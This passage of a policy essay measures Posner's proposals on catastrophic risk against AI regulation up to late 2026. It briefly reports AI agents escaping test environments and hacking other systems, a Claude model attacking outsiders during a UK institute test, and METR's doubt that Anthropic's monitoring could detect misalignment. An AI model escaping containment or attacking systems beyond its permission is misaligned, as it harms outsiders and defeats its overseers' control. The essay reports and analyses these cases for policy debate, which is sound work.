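But Jones's result of zero depends on the shape of his curve, in which the first billion dollars achieves little more than the tenth billion. Real programs usually start with whatever is cheap and effective, as asteroid surveys start with the largest asteroids. Nobody has measured how well AI safety spending works, and Jones's range runs from useless to almost completely effective. His model is better than Posner's division because people have to state their assumption about effectiveness to use it, but they can't use it to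 find out whether that assumption is right.

### Sums built on guesses

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), thought ignorance of the odds was the "weakest link" in Posner's argument, because nobody can know that society does too little about one risk and too much about another without knowing how big the risks are. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling was harsher. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005), she found two books in *Catastrophe*, a fine one about disasters and the limits of economic method, and a disappointing one in which Posner clings to the method anyway.

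Their objection is stronger for AI than for most of the dangers Posner analyzed. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of asteroid strikes from craters and known orbits, but the figures for AI come from asking people what they think. Multiplying those figures by $16.4 quadrillion gives a result that is still based on opinion.

Even if they gave up cost-benefit analysis, governments would still have to choose how much to spend, and they tend to choose very little by default. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) points out that the White House office that reviews US regulations applies cost-benefit analysis to rules that agencies propose, but not to their choice to do nothing. For many catastrophic risks, inaction is the bigger danger, so the analysis leaves out the most important decision. The paper proposes that the office review catastrophic risks and possible responses directly.

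Posner's answer to deep uncertainty was what he called the tolerable-windows approach. Officials look for a budget range that is "neither grossly inadequate nor grossly excessive" (p. 184) instead of seeking the best budget. This approach gives modest but usable guidance on AI. A budget of $100 million looks grossly inadequate on most assumptions that take the risk seriously, but the calculations cannot settle whether the right figure is $5 billion or $500 billion. Fischhoff also thought economics could inform the choice without dictating it.

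Projects to avert different catastrophes also have to be paid for from the same money. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2014) analyzed how governments should choose among them. According to the American Economic Association's account, governments should weigh all the possible sources of catastrophe at once, which conventional analysis rarely does. Each project makes society poorer, so paying for the next one hurts more. Spending Jones's baseline share of GDP on each of six dangers would take 95 percent of GDP, although each project might look worthwhile alone.

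Jones thinks other existential risks are small enough to make little difference to his result. That may be true of asteroids, but it is harder to accept for bioterrorism, because one of his two main AI dangers is a deadly virus that someone designs with AI's help. Posner would have classed that as bioterrorism, and a government that analyzed AI and bioterrorism separately could easily count the same deaths twice.

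### How much risk is growth worth?

Posner also proposed what he called a modest version of the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. In Parson's summary, Posner argues that happiness rises only weakly with wealth, and that rich people spend more and more on goods whose appeal is that others lack them. Making rich societies richer therefore does little for welfare and rarely justifies an increase in catastrophic risk. Parson thought this might well be correct, but complained that Posner never made it precise or said when he was using it.

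Faster economic growth is one of the main benefits AI developers promise. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when society should accept existential risk in return for it. In one example, reported by The Digital Speaker's *AI*, growth of 10 percent a year makes people about 50 times richer over 40 years, while AI carries a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. People might accept that trade-off, although the total risk over the 40 years is about one in three.

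How much risk of extinction people should accept for AI's benefits depends on how fast extra money loses its value. Jones's figures for an average American imply that each remaining year of life is worth about 4.5 times what the person spends in it. Suppose AI would immediately make everyone 50 times richer, but with a one-time risk of killing everyone. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the gain is worth 3.9 on the same scale, and a purely selfish person should accept a risk of up to 46 percent. Jones's 2025 model assumes that extra money loses value faster. Under that assumption, the gain can never exceed 1, however rich people become, and the limit drops to about 18 percent. If Posner was right that further wealth adds almost nothing to welfare, the acceptable risk is close to zero.

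His principle is persuasive for people who are already rich, but most people aren't, and fiftyfold growth would transform a poor country. It also has little bearing on health. Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra goods do. If AI would double the remaining years of someone who cared only about living longer, that person should accept any risk below 50 percent.

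Few people would want their government to take that gamble on everyone's behalf, and most care about their children and grandchildren. But governments can justify precaution without putting the far future first. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to guard against catastrophes, including those from AI. They say that arguments from the vast number of possible future people would demand extreme sacrifices that a democracy could not impose.

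Slowing AI down is harder to evaluate than spending on safety, since a delay also postpones any cures AI might bring. An online extension of Jones's growth model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, estimated the best length for a pause. In August 2025 its author reported a coding error and said that, in the corrected results, some pauses were worthwhile after all.

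## Who should judge and control dangerous research? Posner's proposals against AI policy

Someone has to supply the probabilities for all of Posner's calculations, and he did not trust scientists to do this alone for their own research. He writes at the start of *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* that the necessary measures "cannot be left to scientists". His main example was the safety review of RHIC, the Brookhaven collider.

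### The collider's safety team

In July 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* to readers who feared that RHIC would create a black hole. Kapusta (2008) tells the story in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*. Wilczek dismissed black holes but called strangelets a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", adding that a doomsday was not plausible. Newspapers took up the subject, and the laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists for a report: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out, Wilczek himself.

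The *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded a catastrophe, and found no reason to delay the collider. According to Stone, Posner objected that the laboratory had picked the reviewers itself and that their careers stood to gain if RHIC succeeded (p. 189). They even hoped the machine would produce a strangelet (p. 192). Posner wanted an analysis by "neutral experts" before any upgrade (p. 196).

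Kapusta, himself a physicist, defends the team. To his knowledge, Busza and Sandweiss had never worked on the same experiment, Jaffe and Wilczek had never written a paper together, and physicists enjoy finding mistakes in each other's work. That is a good answer to a charge of collusion, but Posner was worried about a shared interest, and even rivals may agree that a machine they all want should run.

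One of the team's arguments did have a flaw. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, which seems to show that such collisions are safe. But a second group of physicists, Arnon Dar and two colleagues, noticed that a strangelet formed on the Moon might break up against another nucleus before it could grow. They put the risk over RHIC's ten years at no more than 1 in 50 million. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) that with six billion people alive, this limit still allows for 120 expected deaths. Physics can't settle whether an experiment is worth that many deaths. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Posner similarly complains that Jaffe's committee found the risk slight but never weighed it against the benefits.

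US law gave nobody else the job of judging the risk. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, explains that federal agencies are immune from most lawsuits. The main exception allows only claims for damages, and it excludes agencies' judgements about policy, such as how much risk is acceptable. By contrast, regulators often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. By 2016 Brookhaven had upgraded RHIC without a new safety assessment.

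AI companies have no such immunity, but Johnson's other point also applies to them. The threat of damages makes people careful only if somebody will be left to sue, so anything that could cause an irreversible catastrophe has to be checked before it goes ahead.

### What Posner proposed

Stone presents the legal and educational reforms as remedies for AI as well as other risks. Posner's remaining proposals were general or aimed at other dangers. In the table, "adopted" means a law or standing body now does for AI roughly what Posner proposed, and "partly adopted" means one does some of it, or does so only in some places. The scores measure resemblance to his proposals, not his influence, since lawmakers had many other sources for the same ideas.

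| Proposal | Danger it was meant for | AI policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral experts to check risk assessments | Particle accelerators | Partly adopted |
| Lawyers and judges who are comfortable with science | General, including AI | Partly adopted |
| A science court | General, including AI | Not adopted |
| A center for catastrophic-risk assessment and response | General | Partly adopted |
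| A board able to forbid risky projects | Research such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics | Partly adopted |
| Strong international agencies | Global warming and bioterrorism | Not adopted |
| Limits on research and its publication | Bioterrorism | Not adopted |
| Limits on what foreign students study | Bioterrorism | Not adopted |
| Fewer civil liberties | Terrorism | Not adopted |

Reviewers disagree about Posner's position on foreign students. Complete Review lists a restriction on their advanced study of science among his ideas, and WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005) describes him as open to one. Stone, who gives a more detailed account, reports that Posner opposed a complete ban because the students would go to another country, and that he thought the existing limits on access to the deadliest pathogens were enough (p. 222). The United States has since barred some Chinese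 graduate students with military links, but it does not restrict the study of AI as a subject.

Posner was willing to consider restricting civil liberties through much more surveillance and harsher policing to stop terrorists. AI law has instead moved toward protecting civil liberties. California's AI law, for example, protects employees who report dangers at their own companies.

### A court for science

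Posner took antitrust law as his model for educating lawyers in science. Few antitrust lawyers are economists, but they know some economics and work with people who know more. He suggested that law students might have to show proficiency in a natural science (p. 203). Law schools have not required this, although many now teach courses on AI. A few judges already have some technical knowledge. William Alsup, who ruled in 2025 on Anthropic's use of books to train its models, had learned some of the programming language Java for an earlier case.

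The science court, a more radical idea, would have no jury. A judge with some competence in the relevant science would sit at a round table with scientists chosen by a neutral procedure and discuss the evidence with them (p. 213). The United States has no such court for AI, and its ordinary courts hear AI disputes.

Peter McCluskey was glad to do without a science court. Posner had admitted that the nearest existing example, the federal court for patent appeals, had "not yielded convincing evidence" of doing better than ordinary courts. McCluskey cited Jaffe and Lerner's book *Innovation and Its Discontents* as strong evidence that the patent court had let special interests dominate the patent system, and he expected a science court to favor scientific researchers in the same way. Fischhoff voiced a similar suspicion, which he attributed to a cynic, that scientists like courts in which they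 judge their own disputes by their own methods.

Capture is a greater danger with AI, because many of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work or have worked for the companies that build them. The best reply is that a court hearing cases from every science would not depend on any one industry the way a patent court depends on patent lawyers and their clients. Posner's judges would also volunteer for the work (p. 211) and could return to other cases. But he would still give scientists a large role in judging science, which is in tension with his complaint about RHIC.

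Johnson thinks generalist judges may do better than agencies at deciding whether a small risk of disaster is acceptable, partly because judges have no stake in the experiment. McCluskey's own solution was for ordinary courts to weigh scientific papers by their citations and the journal's reputation. That would not help much with AI, where the crucial evidence is often in a company's unpublished records.

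### A center and a board

The United States has carried out part of Posner's proposal for a center to assess catastrophic risks. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defense bill. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess risks that could set back civilization or cause extinction, and to report on them every ten years. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by the research organization RAND, covered AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Posner's book discusses the same kinds of danger. Unlike these periodic reports, a center would monitor the risks continuously. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 33 times in the ten years between reports.

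Government AI institutes do some of the monitoring. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The institutes gave governments staff who could test advanced models, but they relied on companies to cooperate and could not ban a model. They can also create risks. The UK institute was running the July 2026 test in which a Claude model attacked outsiders, and had itself decided to leave internet access on, so Johnson's warning about agencies that judge their own experiments applies to safety agencies too.

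Posner also wanted a federal board to review all projects in certain fields of research and forbid any that posed an "undue risk to human survival" (quoted in Kapusta). The United States has no comparable board for AI.

The European Union has come closer. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

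These powers apply mainly to products, whereas Posner's board would have judged the research before it began. That difference could decide the case. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the EU law's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission can keep a dangerous model off the market but cannot regulate the experiment that made it dangerous.

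### What the American states require

Three American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a similar law, effective January 1, 2027, that covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

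The states use "catastrophic risk" more broadly than Posner does. Under California's definition, an incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people could qualify. This broader definition makes the law more useful, because companies have to report warning signs far short of a disaster.

McCluskey's broader criticism was that Posner's solutions "do little to fix the bad incentives" behind the lack of preparation. AI developers earn money by releasing models quickly, while everyone shares the danger. A law could change these incentives by making carelessness expensive, but New York's fines look too small to do so. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in every ten minutes or so. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

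The libertarian reviewer in Mises Daily objects to the whole approach because he thinks the state is more dangerous than the disasters it promises to prevent. His best example is the RHIC collider, which the government owned and private investors had little reason to build. "No government money, no risk", he writes. This argument doesn't fit AI well, because private companies build the leading systems, largely with private money. The reviewer also considers whether Bill Gates should be allowed to build such a collider, and concludes in a footnote that probably nobody should, because the harm couldn't be confined to people who had agreed to the risk. A libertarian could accept AI regulation on the same grounds.

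His fear of abuse is harder to answer. A government able to block a model for safety reasons could also block one for political reasons, and might exempt its own military systems. Disclosure laws are the least open to this abuse, because they give the public more information and give officials little power to forbid anything. But they also offer the least protection if a company discloses a serious risk and continues anyway.

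### An outside check on Anthropic

Posner's complaint about RHIC fits AI companies well, since they usually assess the dangers of their own models. Anthropic's risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. In October METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

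METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

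The disagreement about why the risk is low matters more than the agreement that it is low. If good safeguards keep the danger low, better models may be safe too, but if it is low only because current models aren't capable enough, we can't count on it staying low as they improve. The RHIC team's successors never had this problem, because building a better collider doesn't change the laws of physics.

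The review is clearly better than what Brookhaven arranged, because METR does not build the models and saw evidence that the public could not. But METR depends on a company's cooperation to see such evidence and cannot make the company act on its criticism. It judged only the size of the risk. As with RHIC, nobody officially decided whether the benefits justified the risk.

Illinois will require outside audits, but how independent they are will depend on who chooses the auditors. If developers choose and pay their own, as companies usually do for financial audits, the auditors will have the kind of conflict of interest Posner warned about.

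### International agencies

Posner thought countries would not restrict dangerous research on their own, because their rivals would continue it (p. 186). He proposed an environmental protection agency under the United Nations (p. 216) and a separate agency against bioweapons. The bioweapons agency would set standards for securing laboratories, keep dangerous people away from pathogens and training, regulate what researchers published, and check that countries complied (pp. 219-20). A similar agency for AI might inspect the security of the most capable models and control who could use them.

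No such agency exists. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His proposal is much closer to Posner's idea, but so far it is only an appeal.

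Parson, who disliked much else in the book, praised its call for powerful international organizations. McCluskey objected that a single central authority has the faults of a monopoly, while people can choose between many small governments. That argument is reasonable for taxes or zoning but much less persuasive for extinction, because nobody can escape extinction by moving to another jurisdiction.

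Stone doubted that an international agency could force the United States to do anything. He put more hope in California, whose market was so large that its emissions rules might change how manufacturers built cars everywhere. Something like this has begun with AI. California passed its law first, New York and Illinois followed, and a company that writes a safety framework for California has little reason to write a different one elsewhere. Stone's approach has produced more binding rules than Posner's, but it cannot constrain a foreign developer that does not need the American market.

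### The dispute over cryptography

In early December 2026 the American government reportedly tried to restrict one kind of AI research directly. According to a New York Times report summarized in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to pause their work on cryptography and leave any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in encryption methods. They announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

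Posner would probably have sympathized with the agency. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, he recommends that governments consider limiting the publication of bioterror "recipes". He also warns that hiring more people to defend against biological attacks increases the number who know how to carry one out. Cryptography has the same problem, since researchers test a code by trying to break it.

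The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued the other side in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A case from the 1970s partly supports her. IBM discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers while it was designing a new encryption standard, and kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later discovered the method independently and published it. A few years after that, in 1994, the IBM researcher Don Coppersmith confirmed that IBM had found it first and kept it secret. The secret lasted about 15 years, and during that time the standard was protected because IBM had designed it to resist the attack. A rival using AI to do the research might find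 such a method in only months.

This suggests a compromise in which researchers keep looking for weaknesses but withhold the details of an attack while others repair the systems it threatens. The companies' statement is close to this. A pause makes sense only if foreign laboratories are far behind or will also pause. Goldwasser's case is also stronger for encryption than it would be for biology, because engineers can replace a weak code with a stronger one, though it may take years, while nobody can redesign the human body to resist a new virus.

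Somebody still has to decide how long to keep each secret. Parson saw this problem in Posner's plans for bioterrorism. He accepted that some limits on research and liberty might be justified, but the debate about them would have to be partly secret, and he was "deeply skeptical" about whom to trust with the decision. His problem applies to the NSA and the companies, since neither is a neutral expert by Posner's own standard for RHIC. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to keep a weakness secret for longer than the public would. The companies have products and reputations to protect.

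The best answer to Parson is to let independent specialists see the secret evidence and publish as much of their judgement as they safely can. A panel of cryptographers did something similar in November, when Anthropic published a new attack on one family of codes. The panel found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the current US standards. It expected the attack to improve, and advised continuing the move to codes that can withstand quantum computers. The panel could discuss its reasons openly because Anthropic had published the work. If the weakness were secret, the public would have to trust the panel's word, and perhaps the government's choice of members.
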